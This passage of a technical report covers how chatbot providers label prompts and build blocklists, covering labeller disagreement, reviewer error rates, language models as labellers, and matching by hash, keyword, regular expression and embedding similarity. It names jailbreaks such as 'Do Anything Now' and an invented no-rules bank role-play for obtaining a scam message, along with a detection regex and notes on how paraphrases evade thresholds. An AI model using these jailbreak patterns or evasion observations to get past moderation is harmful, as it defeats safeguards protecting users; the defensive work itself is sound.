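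About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious but only 3.66% of the pairs had a harmful response, so the prompt and response labels could have matched on at most about 50.7% of pairs. The prompt labels still predict harmful responses better than a coin toss would. The published totals imply that roughly 97% of the harmful responses followed a prompt labelled malicious (high recall), but that only about 7% of the responses to such prompts were harmful (very low precision).

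Part of the gap arises because two of the four collections use "malicious" for prompt injections, which need not ask for anything harmful. But most of it comes from models that refused or answered safely, and a prompt's label doesn't indicate which models will do so. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven.

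The label "harmful" on the bank role-play records what the user wanted but not whether he got his scam message. A blocklist runs before the model responds, so it needs labels on prompts. Labels on responses help the provider decide which confirmed attacks to deal with first, but they go out of date when the provider changes its model.

People also disagree when they can see the model's response. Two people labelled 1,050 of the prompt-response pairs, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.6% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.66. These figures imply that both people marked 93 pairs as harmful and that only one of them marked another 78.

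| | Labeller B: harmful | Labeller B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller A: harmful | 93 | 68 |
| Labeller A: harmless | 10 | 879 |

The two labellers agreed on 93 (54%) of the 171 pairs that at least one of them marked harmful. Of the rest, A alone marked 68 as harmful and the other labeller alone marked 10. Careless slips would probably have produced similar numbers in each direction, so the imbalance suggests that A had a broader idea of what counts as harmful.

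### What reviewers' mistakes do to a list

In the invented million prompts, the classifier flagged 950 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones. Suppose a reviewer reads all 10,940 and labels 90% of each kind correctly. She confirms 855 harmful prompts as harmful, but also 999 harmless ones. If each confirmed prompt becomes a blocklist entry, more than half the entries are wrong, because she reviewed about ten times as many harmless prompts as harmful ones. Each wrong entry can keep blocking harmless prompts until someone removes it.

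Assuming that labellers are right 90% of the time is not too pessimistic. If their errors were unrelated and equally common on harmful and harmless prompts, the 94.4% agreement between Abdelnasser's experts would mean that each was right about 97% of the time. The estimated 78% agreement between the AIMS students would mean that each was right about 87% of the time.

The provider can ask for a second opinion. The table assumes that every reviewer is right 90% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated.

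| Rule | Harmful prompts listed | Harmless prompts listed | Share of entries wrong | Prompts read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 855 | 999 | 54% | 10,940 |
| Two reviewers must agree | 770 | 100 | 11% | 12,794 |
| Two reviewers, and a third settles disagreements | 923 | 280 | 23% | 23,849 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree removes about 900 wrong entries and loses about 85 correct ones. It adds little work, because the second reviewer reads only the 1,854 prompts that the first one confirmed. At the AIMS students' pace, this adds about 29 hours to the original 173. But a reviewer who knows that a colleague has confirmed every prompt in the queue may be inclined to agree, so the provider should mix in some prompts that the colleague rejected. Calling in a third reviewer keeps more real attacks, but it lets through nearly three times as many harmless prompts and almost doubles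 the reading.

In practice the second check helps less than this, because reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same prompts. Suppose that 80% of the flagged prompts are easy and each reviewer gets 2.5% of those wrong, while the other 20% are hard and each reviewer gets 40% of those wrong. Each reviewer's overall error rate is still 10%. But two reviewers now agree on the wrong verdict for about 325 harmless prompts instead of 100, nearly all of them hard ones, even though neither reviewer has influenced the other. A classifier's false alarms are probably harder to judge than average, since they are harmless prompts that look harmful.

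Reviewers can also share a misunderstanding. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. The researchers fitted a short set of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. They found that some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user behaved badly, even when the chatbot responded well.

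A shared misunderstanding of this kind could put thousands of harmless requests on the invented list. The classifier's 9,990 false alarms include 3,000 requests in jailbreak wrappers. If the policy forbids only harmful requests, but both reviewers believe it forbids wrappers too, they will put all 3,000 on the list, and a third reviewer with the same belief wouldn't remove any.

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish such misreadings from two other causes of disagreement. One is an unclear policy. Their raters differed, for example, on whether a chatbot that changes the subject has responded safely enough. The other is that people understand the policy but have different values. Better training helps with misreadings and better wording helps with an unclear policy, but if values differ, the provider has to decide whose view to follow. A majority vote treats all three causes alike. Oesterling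 and colleagues don't measure how strongly errors are correlated. With 10% error rates, two reviews could therefore leave anywhere from 100 wrong entries, if mistakes are unrelated, to 999, if both reviewers make exactly the same ones.

### OpenAI's checks on its labellers

Adding reviewers can't correct a mistake that they all make, so a provider also has to check how they understand the policy. In the system that OpenAI described in 2022, outside contractors labelled the data and OpenAI's own auditors checked their work. The company held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous cases and those on which labellers and auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples. These sessions are the part of the system most likely to uncover a shared misreading, unless the auditors share it too.

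The audits themselves used small, deliberately chosen samples. For each of eight categories, an auditor relabelled ten random prompts that labellers had marked as belonging to it and ten to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%. The ten marked prompts reveal harmless text that labellers wrongly marked, and the ten high-scoring ones reveal violations they overlooked. OpenAI then treated the auditor's labels as correct and computed the labellers' F1:

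$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Suppose the auditor confirms that eight of the ten marked prompts are violations. Among the ten high-scoring prompts, she finds seven violations. The labellers had marked five of those seven and had correctly passed the three prompts that weren't violations. That gives 13 true positives, two false positives and two false negatives, so F1 is 26/30, or 0.87. F1 doesn't count true negatives, so the many obviously harmless prompts can't inflate the score. Separate scores for each category also show which part of the policy labellers need to practise.

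Ten prompts can reveal a serious problem but are too few to measure a small one. If the auditor confirms nine out of ten, the labellers' true precision could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The high-scoring sample also leaves out violations that both the labellers and the classifier missed.

To find remaining labelling errors, OpenAI periodically split its training data in two and trained a separate model on each half. Each model then scored the half it had not been trained on, and software flagged every example whose existing label differed from the model's prediction. Auditors read a random sample of the flagged examples. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, labellers went through all the flagged examples again.

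This is an efficient way to find isolated labelling mistakes. If labellers have marked nearly every no-rules role-play as harmful and missed one, a model trained on the other half of the data will probably give that one a different label. The method works much less well on consistent mistakes. If labellers have marked all the harmless role-plays as harmful, both halves contain the same error, and the models' predictions match the wrong labels.

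## Language models as labellers and the work left to people

A provider can also give its written policy to a language model and have the model label the prompts. The model may suggest a label for a person to confirm or change. Several models may label each prompt, or one model may label it several times under different instructions, and the provider accepts a label when the results agree. The model may also do all the labelling while people check a small sample.

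### Suggested labels, votes and spot checks

Checking suggested labels can take longer than labelling without them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid 410 people to tag excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. In the main experiment, people without suggestions took 54 seconds per excerpt, while people with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. People with suggestions felt more confident, and they accepted so many that the overall distribution of labels changed. Language models scored higher when the resulting labels were used as the correct answers in a test.

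Many excerpts plausibly fitted several themes, so people could accept a suggestion without making an obvious mistake. Borderline prompts can also plausibly fit more than one label. If a model suggests "harmful" for every prompt asking for a role-play without rules, reviewers may accept the label, and an audit against their labels will then overstate the model's accuracy. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) used GPT-4 to assign the first labels to its test prompts and had people review only the ambiguous cases, which may favour GPT-4 in the evaluation.

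Having people label first is safer. For the WildGuard test set, Han, Rao and colleagues had three people label each item, then ran GPT-4 and inspected the items where its labels differed from theirs. This order can reveal human mistakes without the model influencing anyone's first answer, though a mistake that the model shares with the labellers will go unnoticed.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations, is an early example of voting. To build a classifier for harmful prompts, the researchers gathered prompts from public collections and generated adversarial ones. GPT-4 judged each prompt four times, under different instructions, and the researchers kept a label only if all four judgments agreed. They then added about 1,300 generated harmful prompts to cover more kinds of harm, and trained a small Llama 2 model on the resulting 8,786 harmful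 and 7,486 harmless prompts.

People labelled the validation set, and the researchers kept 3,091 prompts on which at least two people agreed. The classifier was right on 90% of the plain prompts but only 81% of the adversarial ones. The 81% is probably an overestimate, because the validation set left out prompts that people couldn't agree on. The unanimity rule similarly removed prompts from the training set when GPT-4's judgments differed.

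Voting among different models helps a little. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with crowdworkers on 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. For hate speech, single models' agreement with the majority of three people ranged from a kappa of 0.28 to 0.46, and votes among three models averaged 0.43. For conspiracy claims, single models ranged from 0.56 to 0.62, and votes among three models averaged 0.62. Voting therefore limits the effect of picking a poor model but hardly improves on a good one. Votes among five models agreed with people slightly less than votes among three.

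If people only spot-check the labels, the size of the check matters. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people reviewed 128 items from a dataset for training guard models. One agreed with every label, and the other disagreed with one. Even if a reviewer finds no errors in 128 items, the true error rate could still be about 2.3%. At that rate, a labeller would wrongly mark about 23,000 harmless prompts as harmful in the invented set of a million, which contains only 1,000 harmful prompts.

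### Training a classifier on a model's labels

The TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, which found little benefit from active learning, also compared human and model labels as training data. Hakimi and colleagues trained four types of small classifier in each of seven conditions, which differed in the source of the labels, the method of choosing comments, and the number of labels. They tested the classifiers against the majority verdicts of several crowdworkers. The table gives the results for the largest set of labels from each source. F1 is averaged over the two classes (hostile to immigrants or not) and then over the four classifiers.

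| Source of labels | Labels | Labelling cost | Average F1 | False alarms per missed comment | Share of errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 3,800 | $316 | 0.73 | 2.13 | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.75 | 2.15 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | Run on the researchers' own hardware | 0.74 | 3.23 | 21–39% |

GPT-5.2's labels produced better classifiers than the human labels for three of the four types, at about a tenth of the cost. With 3,800 labels from each source, the results were about equal. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had the same balance of false alarms and misses as those trained on human labels, while those trained on Qwen3.5's labels had proportionally more false alarms. With either model's labels, the classifiers were more often confident when wrong. In active learning, a sampler that selects examples with scores near 0.5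 will miss these confident mistakes.

The comparison is a little unfair to people because each human training label came from one crowdworker, while the test used majority verdicts, and crowdworkers agreed only moderately (an alpha of 0.43 in the main round). GPT-5.2 was not especially accurate by human standards either, since crowdworkers confirmed only 61% of the comments it had marked as hostile. The model's advantage seems to come largely from how many labels it can produce on a small budget.

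The number of comments labelled hostile also depended on how the question was asked. When asked for one overall verdict, GPT-5.2 marked 7,847 of the 25,974 comments as hostile. When asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively, it marked 5,651. Splitting the question had already improved agreement among human labellers, whose kappa was just 0.175 in an early trial with a single question.

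These results come from short German TikTok comments about one subject, in a pool where more than a fifth were hostile. Chatbot prompts can be much longer and cover many kinds of harm, and harmful ones are far rarer. Some are also written to mislead a model, which TikTok comments usually aren't. The cost advantage should carry over to prompts, but the quality of the resulting classifiers may not. The WildTeaming classifier's trouble with adversarial prompts is one reason to doubt that it will.

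### People and models reading the same definitions

Berlin and Swanda tested whether models apply a detailed policy more consistently than people do. Cisco's definition of harassment alone is more than 300 lines long, with decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. Three people and three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used the same definitions to label user intent in 392 test conversations. The table shows how often each group of three was not unanimous.

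| Category | People, per 1,000 conversations | Models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The difference is about two of the 392 conversations for harassment and about four for hate speech. It is large only for non-violent crime, the broadest category. Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most people disagreed with most models and found two common human mistakes. People often filed a conversation only under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when it also belonged under non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming words without applying the exclusions, for example by flagging a death threat with no identifiable target.

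People may have made the first mistake partly because they treated the categories as alternatives, whereas the models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each one. Asking people the same separate questions might narrow the gap, as splitting the question did for the TikTok labellers. Getting people to remember hundreds of lines of rules is harder, and the rules change too often for a provider to retrain its labellers every time.

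Models given looser instructions disagree more. Oesterling and colleagues had five models, GPT-4o and four smaller ones, label responses about drugs and weapons without detailed guidelines. Pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the samples. When three labellers split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, so the average pair of Cisco's models disagreed on about 0.9% of conversations for hate speech and 5.6% for non-violent crime. Cisco's models were newer and larger and labelled different material, so its definitions can't explain all of the difference.

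A second experiment isolates the effect of the definitions better. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 24 of every 1,000 real chatbot conversations when they read a one-paragraph definition, and in 1 of every 1,000 with the full definition. Both rates are low partly because harassment is rare. If it occurs in 0.88% of conversations, as in Cisco's own traffic, 1,000 conversations would include about nine harassing ones and one disagreement.

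### When models share a mistake

Berlin and Swanda argue that a detection system needs consistent labels. Inconsistency does mean that some labels are wrong, but a labeller can also make the same mistake every time. A thermometer that always reads three degrees high is consistent, and three of them from the same factory would give the same wrong reading.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a group of models provides. He had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $k$ models, the effective number of independent votes is

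$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

The average correlation $\bar\rho$ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. A provider that sent people only the items the models disagreed on would have missed these errors.

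Those weren't safety judgments, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an even stronger correlation on safety data in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, which makes the three models worth about 1.4 independent votes. The models were right on 71% of the pairs on average, and their majority vote was right on 68%. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

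These studies count any disagreement with the human reference label as an error. If the reference labels contain systematic mistakes, good models will appear to share errors when they are right. This could explain some of the correlation on the safety data, where even the best models often disagreed with the reference. Treating three matching labels as three separate confirmations would still be unwise.

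The effect on a blocklist is easy to calculate. If two models each have an error rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of items on which both are wrong is

$$e^2+\rho\,e(1-e)$$

Suppose that two models review the 9,990 harmless prompts flagged by the hypothetical classifier, and each wrongly confirms 10% of them as adversarial. If their errors are unrelated, both models confirm about 100 of the same prompts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the figure Hossain and colleagues found for the same three models on a general benchmark, both confirm about 600. If agreement between two reviewers is enough to add a prompt to the blocklist, all of these harmless prompts would be added.

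When language models share a labelling mistake, a classifier trained on their labels learns it as if it were policy. The TikTok labels contain a likely example. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 used the label "hostile" at a rate 49 percentage points above the human rate, and Qwen3.5 at a rate 55 points above it. Using one model to check the other would have revealed little, and more labels from either would have repeated the error. The topic was too small to noticeably affect the overall scores, so an evaluation that reports only averages could miss such a mistake.

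### What a label costs

In both of the recent studies that give costs, models are far cheaper than people.

| Study | Material | Person, per item | Model, per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues | Short comment, one final label | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Wang and colleagues | Social media post, five yes-or-no labels | $0.13 | $0.00005 to $0.009 |

The $0.083 is somewhat high for a single judgment because it divides the whole bill by 5,000 comments, 1,200 of which had three or six labellers each. A single judgment cost about five cents. But prompts can take longer to label than comments. The students who labelled the borderline AIMS prompts took 57 seconds per prompt, which would cost about 24 cents at the $15 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid.

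Human review of the 10,940 flagged prompts in the invented example would cost roughly $900 to $2,600, at 8 to 24 cents each. At the price in the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 could review them for about $11 and label all one million prompts for about $1,000. Longer prompts would raise that figure, as would a 300-line definition that the model has to read with every prompt. Labelling everything would also bring back the base-rate problem.

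Human labels remain necessary for testing, which takes up much of the labelling effort. More than half of the human judgments in the TikTok study went into its 1,200-comment test set.

### Harm to the people who read the material

Labellers may spend whole days reading threats, abuse and descriptions of self-harm. *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work linking daily exposure to harmful material with emotional distress and severe psychological trauma. Hakimi and colleagues also give psychological risks as a reason to reduce human labelling. Their crowdworkers knew what the comments contained before accepting the job, could pause or leave without penalty, and received the same pay however fast they worked.

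A provider can blur images or remove their colour. Earlier studies cited by Sarridis and colleagues suggest that these filters can reduce the emotional impact on labellers, but blurring can hide details they need to see and strain their eyes. Blurring is of little use for prompts, since a labeller has to read the text to judge it.

The more direct remedy is to give people fewer items to label. Sarridis and colleagues had a person label a small set of disturbing and harmless images, then gave similar images the same labels automatically. This reduced human labelling by a factor of 13.4, but they did not measure distress. Labelling fewer items may not reduce the harm much, because the items left for people are often the worst. Active learning made undesired content about 12 times as common in OpenAI's labelling queue, so a labeller who read a tenth as many prompts from such a queue would still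 see a slightly larger number of harmful ones than before.

### Work that people still do

People still have to decide what the policy means. At Cisco, a person notices a wrong label, a customer's question with no clear answer or a new attack that fits no category, and decides how the definition should treat it. A model drafts the new wording and checks it for conflicts with other rules, and the person accepts, rejects or redirects it. A series of these changes raised F1 for harassment from 0.47 to 0.65. Some proposals still mislead reviewers, so accepting them without much thought would be risky.

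Writing rules for a model also differs from writing them for people. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) points out that human labellers used to test draft policies on hypothetical cases and report ambiguities. With a model, small changes in format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can change its decisions. The paper suggests comparing those decisions with human labels or expert judgments to check that the model applies the policy as intended.

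Disagreements between models often need a policy decision too. Even with Cisco's full definitions, three frontier models disagreed 191 times on real conversations. In the sample that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, most cases were ambiguous, and the models had relied on different rules in the same document. For example, one rule might treat the presence of a slur as harmful, while another exempts educational use. A person could settle such a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the document hadn't specified.

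Auditors, by contrast, need to read prompts on which the models agree as well as those on which they don't. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted labels for estimating accuracy and finding shared errors. They also used sets of 100 human-labelled examples to choose among several voting rules. The procedure selected a plain majority vote on each of eight outside datasets, so trusted labels are probably more useful for measuring errors than for refining the vote.

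New kinds of attack are the hardest to leave to models. Berlin and Swanda concede that disagreement between models may not be enough to reveal rare cases. If every model labels a new version of the bank role-play as harmless fiction, there is no disagreement to prompt a review. Someone has to find it in a random sample, a user's report or a red-teaming exercise, and recognise that the story is a request for a working scam message. The provider can then correct the training labels and add the prompt to the blocklist.

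## Matching new prompts against a list

Once a reviewer has confirmed the bank role-play as an attack, the provider has to decide how closely a new prompt must resemble it for the software to block that prompt. A broader entry catches more versions of the attack but also blocks more harmless prompts. Labelling mistakes also do more harm when an entry is broad. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a harmless story as an attack, an exact entry blocks only that story, while a similarity entry may block every story like it.

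### Whole-prompt fingerprints

The narrowest kind of entry is a fingerprint of the whole prompt. Software first normalises the text, for example by converting it to lower case and reducing each run of spaces to one. A hash function then turns the normalised text into a short code, often 256 bits long, that is in practice unique to it. Two prompts match if their codes are identical. The check takes far less than a millisecond and hardly slows down as the list grows. A million 256-bit codes fit in 32 megabytes.

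Fingerprints almost never block a prompt that isn't on the list. Their typical error is to miss a reworded version of a listed prompt, because changing a single word produces a completely different code. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the company uses this kind of matching to check images and videos uploaded to its video generator against known child abuse material, with a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. OpenAI rejects and reports confirmed matches, and uses a separate classifier to look for material that isn't yet in the database.

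Exact matching works on prompts because people copy them. In the chatbot conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected, the seven most prominent jailbreaks appeared 9,845 times between April 2023 and May 2024. The most repeated one appeared about 18 times per user, so blocking it would stop many repeat attempts by the same people. But a list of only those seven would have limited reach, because their 9,845 uses equal only about 6% of the number of user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in the same collection.

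The counts can also help decide which attacks to list first. The jailbreak "Do Anything Now" had the most users, 531, but only 16% of its uses led to a response that either of two moderation tools flagged. The most repeated jailbreak had fewer than half as many users, but 62% of its uses led to a flagged response. Its total was roughly 2,400 flagged responses, compared with 370 for "Do Anything Now".

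These figures come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and copying habits may have changed since then. Many jailbreaks are templates into which each user inserts a different request. If someone pastes the no-rules role-play as a first message and asks for the scam text afterwards, the first message is an exact copy, but if they put both in one message, its fingerprint no longer matches. A provider can partly solve this by fingerprinting each paragraph separately.

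### Words and phrases

A word or phrase entry matches any prompt that contains it. Software can search for thousands of entries in a single pass through the text, so this check also takes very little compute. The results depend heavily on whether an entry can match part of a longer word.

In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) documented the errors caused by matching keywords inside longer words. They scored how harmful a model's answers were by adding ten points for each of 31 keywords that appeared anywhere in the text, so "harm" matched "harmless", "drug" matched "drugstore" and "address" matched "addressed". A polite refusal that called a request harmful and illegal could score 30, while a dangerous answer containing none of the keywords scored zero.

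The effect was large enough to make the score misleading. The researchers tested three versions of a model on ten harmful prompts. Each version refused all ten at first, but after further training on harmful examples, they refused only two, three and five. The keyword score should have risen, but it fell for two versions and stayed the same for the third, apparently because the refusals had contained so many of the keywords. This list was used to score answers, not to block prompts, but a blocklist that matched parts of words would have the same problem.

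Matching whole words avoids the drugstore error. *Denied words*, a help page for a commercial chatbot platform, describes a filter that ignores case and punctuation but matches only whole words. An entry for "crypto" matches "CRYPTO!" but not "cryptography". But the customer has to list every form of a word, because "scam" doesn't match "scams" or "scammer".

Whole-word matching doesn't take into account how a word is used. Suppose "password" appears in 50 of the 1,000 harmful prompts in the invented million prompts, and in 5,000 of the harmless ones, mostly from people locked out of an account. An entry for "password" would catch 5% of the attacks with a precision of about 1%. A longer phrase taken from the attack, such as "a character with no rules", would have much better precision but would miss any version worded differently.

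### Regular expressions

A regular expression describes a whole family of texts in a compact notation. An invented entry for the bank role-play might look like this:

`\bpretend (to be|you are)\b.{0,80}\bno rules\b`

Here `\b` marks the edge of a word, the vertical bar separates alternatives, and `.{0,80}` allows up to 80 characters of any kind. After the usual conversion to lower case, the pattern matches "pretend you are Max, a character with no rules", regardless of the character's name or which bank the user mentions later. It also matches a parent's question about a child who likes to "pretend to be a wizard in a game with no rules", but misses a prompt about a character who lives "without any rules".

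Regular expressions can therefore produce both kinds of error, and which kind is more common depends on the person or model that writes them. An engineer can at least see why a pattern matched and change the part responsible. Here, she might require the words "bank" and "password" in the prompt, which would let the wizard prompt through.

Most patterns take very little time to check, but in some widely used software, the time needed to check a badly written pattern can grow exponentially with the length of the text. One such pattern can slow down the whole service. A provider can time each new pattern on long inputs, or use software in which the time is guaranteed to grow only in proportion to the length.

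### Embeddings and similarity thresholds

The broadest kind of entry matches by meaning. The provider stores the embedding of a confirmed attack, computes an embedding for each new prompt and measures how close the two are. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two embeddings, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software blocks the prompt if its similarity to any entry reaches the threshold.

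Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the bank role-play has the embedding (4, 3), whose length is 5. A paraphrase with the embedding (1, 0) has a similarity to it of (4 × 1 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 1), or 0.80.

| New prompt | Embedding | Similarity | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same role-play with another bank | (3, 4) | 0.96 | Blocked | Blocked |
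| A request for a notice warning customers about texts that ask for passwords | (5, 12) | 0.86 | Allowed | Blocked |
| A paraphrase of the attack, with a lender who wants login details | (1, 0) | 0.80 | Allowed | Blocked |
| How long to boil an egg | (−3, 4) | 0.00 | Allowed | Allowed |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.75 catches the paraphrase but also blocks the harmless warning. Any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also block the warning, because the warning is closer to the listed attack than the paraphrase is. A scam and a warning about it share a subject, so their embeddings can easily be similar.

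*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of normalisation. It decodes any encoded passages before computing the embedding, because encoded attacks otherwise look much like harmless text. It then rescales every embedding to a length of 1, so that only its direction matters and the formula reduces to $u\cdot v$.

WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail*, a commercial product, applies this method by comparing each request with every phrase on a list of denied phrases that the customer writes. It compares the entire request, including settings, unless the customer specifies the field that contains the prompt. In one example, the entry "How to hack into a system" and a threshold of 0.80 block a question about breaking into a computer system but allow one about how computer security works.

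WSO2's advice on thresholds is inconsistent. It recommends 0.85 to 0.94 for most uses and warns that 0.60 to 0.74 may block loosely related prompts, yet its default is 0.65 and it suggests starting there. The default is also the same for embeddings from three suppliers, although a score of 0.65 can reflect different degrees of similarity with different embedding models. A customer has to find a suitable threshold by testing on its own traffic.

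Producing the embedding takes nearly all the computing time. WSO2 estimates that this step takes 100 to 500 milliseconds using an outside service, and that the comparisons usually take less than 10 milliseconds. A small model on the provider's own hardware can be much faster. Ahmed and colleagues report 37.6 milliseconds for their whole system, which passes the embedding to a classifier instead of comparing it with a list.

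Storing harmless examples beside the attacks can reduce false alarms. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) tested this at NVIDIA in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*. They collected 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts, kept a fifth for testing, and gave each test prompt the label of its nearest neighbour. With this method, the request for a warning notice in the toy example would pass if the list held a harmless request closer to it than the attack. The table compares this method with two others that use the same embeddings.

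| Method | False positive rate | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the nearest example | 3.13% | 11.96% |
| Average over the ten nearest examples | 4.13% | 12.57% |
| Neural network trained on the embeddings | 2.36% | 13.13% |

Using the nearest example alone worked slightly better than averaging over ten. A classifier trained on the embeddings raised about a quarter fewer false alarms but missed slightly more jailbreaks. At the nearest-example method's false positive rate, a provider would wrongly block about 31,000 harmless prompts in the invented million. The method would probably do worse on new attacks, because the test prompts came from the same collections as the stored examples. The researchers removed duplicates, but near-copies of stored examples could have remained in the test set.

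### Blocklists compared with classifiers

In *Performance and Risk Trade-offs for Multi-word Text Prediction at Scale*, Vashishtha, Prasad and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) compared a list of words and short phrases with classifiers. They studied software that suggests the next few words as someone types. Each filter checked the text typed so far, then again with the suggestion added, and either check could suppress the suggestion. The test sentences came mostly from templates about groups of people, and volunteers judged which suggestions were harmful.

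The table compares the blocklist with two of the classifiers, HateBERT and Google's Perspective. The first five rows give the share of displayed suggestions that were toxic or strongly sensitive. The last row gives the share of characters that users entered by accepting suggestions instead of typing, averaged over four datasets.

| Subject of the sentence | No filter | HateBERT | Perspective | Blocklist |
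|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | 31% | 21% | 24% | 8% |
| Nationality and region | 46% | 29% | 43% | 2% |
| Race | 17% | 6% | 9% | 0% |
| Religion | 39% | 33% | 29% | 9% |
| Sexual orientation | 47% | 45% | 31% | 22% |
| Characters from suggestions | 12.73% | 10.67% | 12.29% | 6.37% |

The blocklist let through the fewest harmful suggestions for every subject, but it halved the product's usefulness. Even on Amazon reviews, which were the closest to ordinary typing, suggestions saved users 35% fewer characters of typing with the blocklist in place. It let through so few harmful suggestions partly because it suppressed whole subjects, for example by blocking all text that contained gender terms, whether or not the text was toxic.

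Gaps in the list also led to unequal treatment. The list appears to have omitted China and the United States but included Ukraine and the Central African Republic, so users writing about those last two countries lost even harmless suggestions. Some terms for sexual orientation were missing, which probably explains why the list let through more harm on that subject than on any other.

The comparison doesn't apply directly to chatbots. Wrongly blocking a prompt leaves a question unanswered, which is worse than making a user type a few more characters because a suggestion was wrongly suppressed. The classifiers were also designed for social media and date from 2021 or earlier. Newer classifiers may catch more harmful text, but a newer word list would still ignore context, so the finding about the blocklist's false alarms will probably hold for longer.

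A list can be corrected faster than a model can be retrained. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, describe a classifier built at Meta that consults a library of labelled examples. They estimate that a change to the library takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining a model usually takes several days to weeks.

### Lists in commercial use

OpenAI has described its use of blocklists mainly for image and video generators. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes text blocklists in various categories, based on the company's work on the previous model, its own search for risks and results from early users. OpenAI extended its list of public figures after finding them in about 3,500 images from an early trial, and it planned a list of living artists whose style the model shouldn't copy.

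A list of names can't block every image of a celebrity, because the early model sometimes drew a recognisable one when the prompt named nobody. Testers also found that harmless words could stand in for forbidden subjects. OpenAI therefore added refusals, automatic rewriting of prompts and a classifier for finished images. In a test with 500 machine-written prompts asking for public figures, the share of images that showed one fell from 2.5% to zero. Because all the measures changed together, the test doesn't isolate the list's effect.

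OpenAI still used text blocklists for its first Sora video model in December 2024. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI tuned its blocklists further after outside testers attacked the system. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes prompt classifiers and a reasoning model that checks inputs and images, but doesn't mention blocklists. OpenAI may still use them, since a system card needn't cover every safeguard.

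Cloud companies let customers write their own blocklists. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, Amazon Bedrock customers can block profanity with a list that Amazon updates, and can add their own words, such as competitors' names. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes a similar feature that also accepts regular expressions.

| Service | Longest entry | Matching rule | Maximum entries |
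|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Three words | Exact | 10,000 |
| Microsoft | 1,000 characters | Exact or regular expression | 10,000 per list |
| *Denied words* | Word or phrase | Whole words, ignoring case and punctuation | 10,000 |

These limits suit forbidden terms better than confirmed attacks. A jailbreak can't fit in three words, and only a short one fits in 1,000 characters, although a regular expression could match a distinctive part of a longer one. Microsoft tells customers that its default classifiers are enough for most moderation and that they can use blocklists to add terms specific to their use.

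### What an entry should record

A list that stores only text soon becomes hard to maintain, because nobody remembers why an entry is there or whether it is safe to delete. The table shows what a provider might record for the bank role-play.

| Field | Example | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Prompt from live traffic, score 0.62, original text attached | An engineer can compare the entry with the attack it came from |
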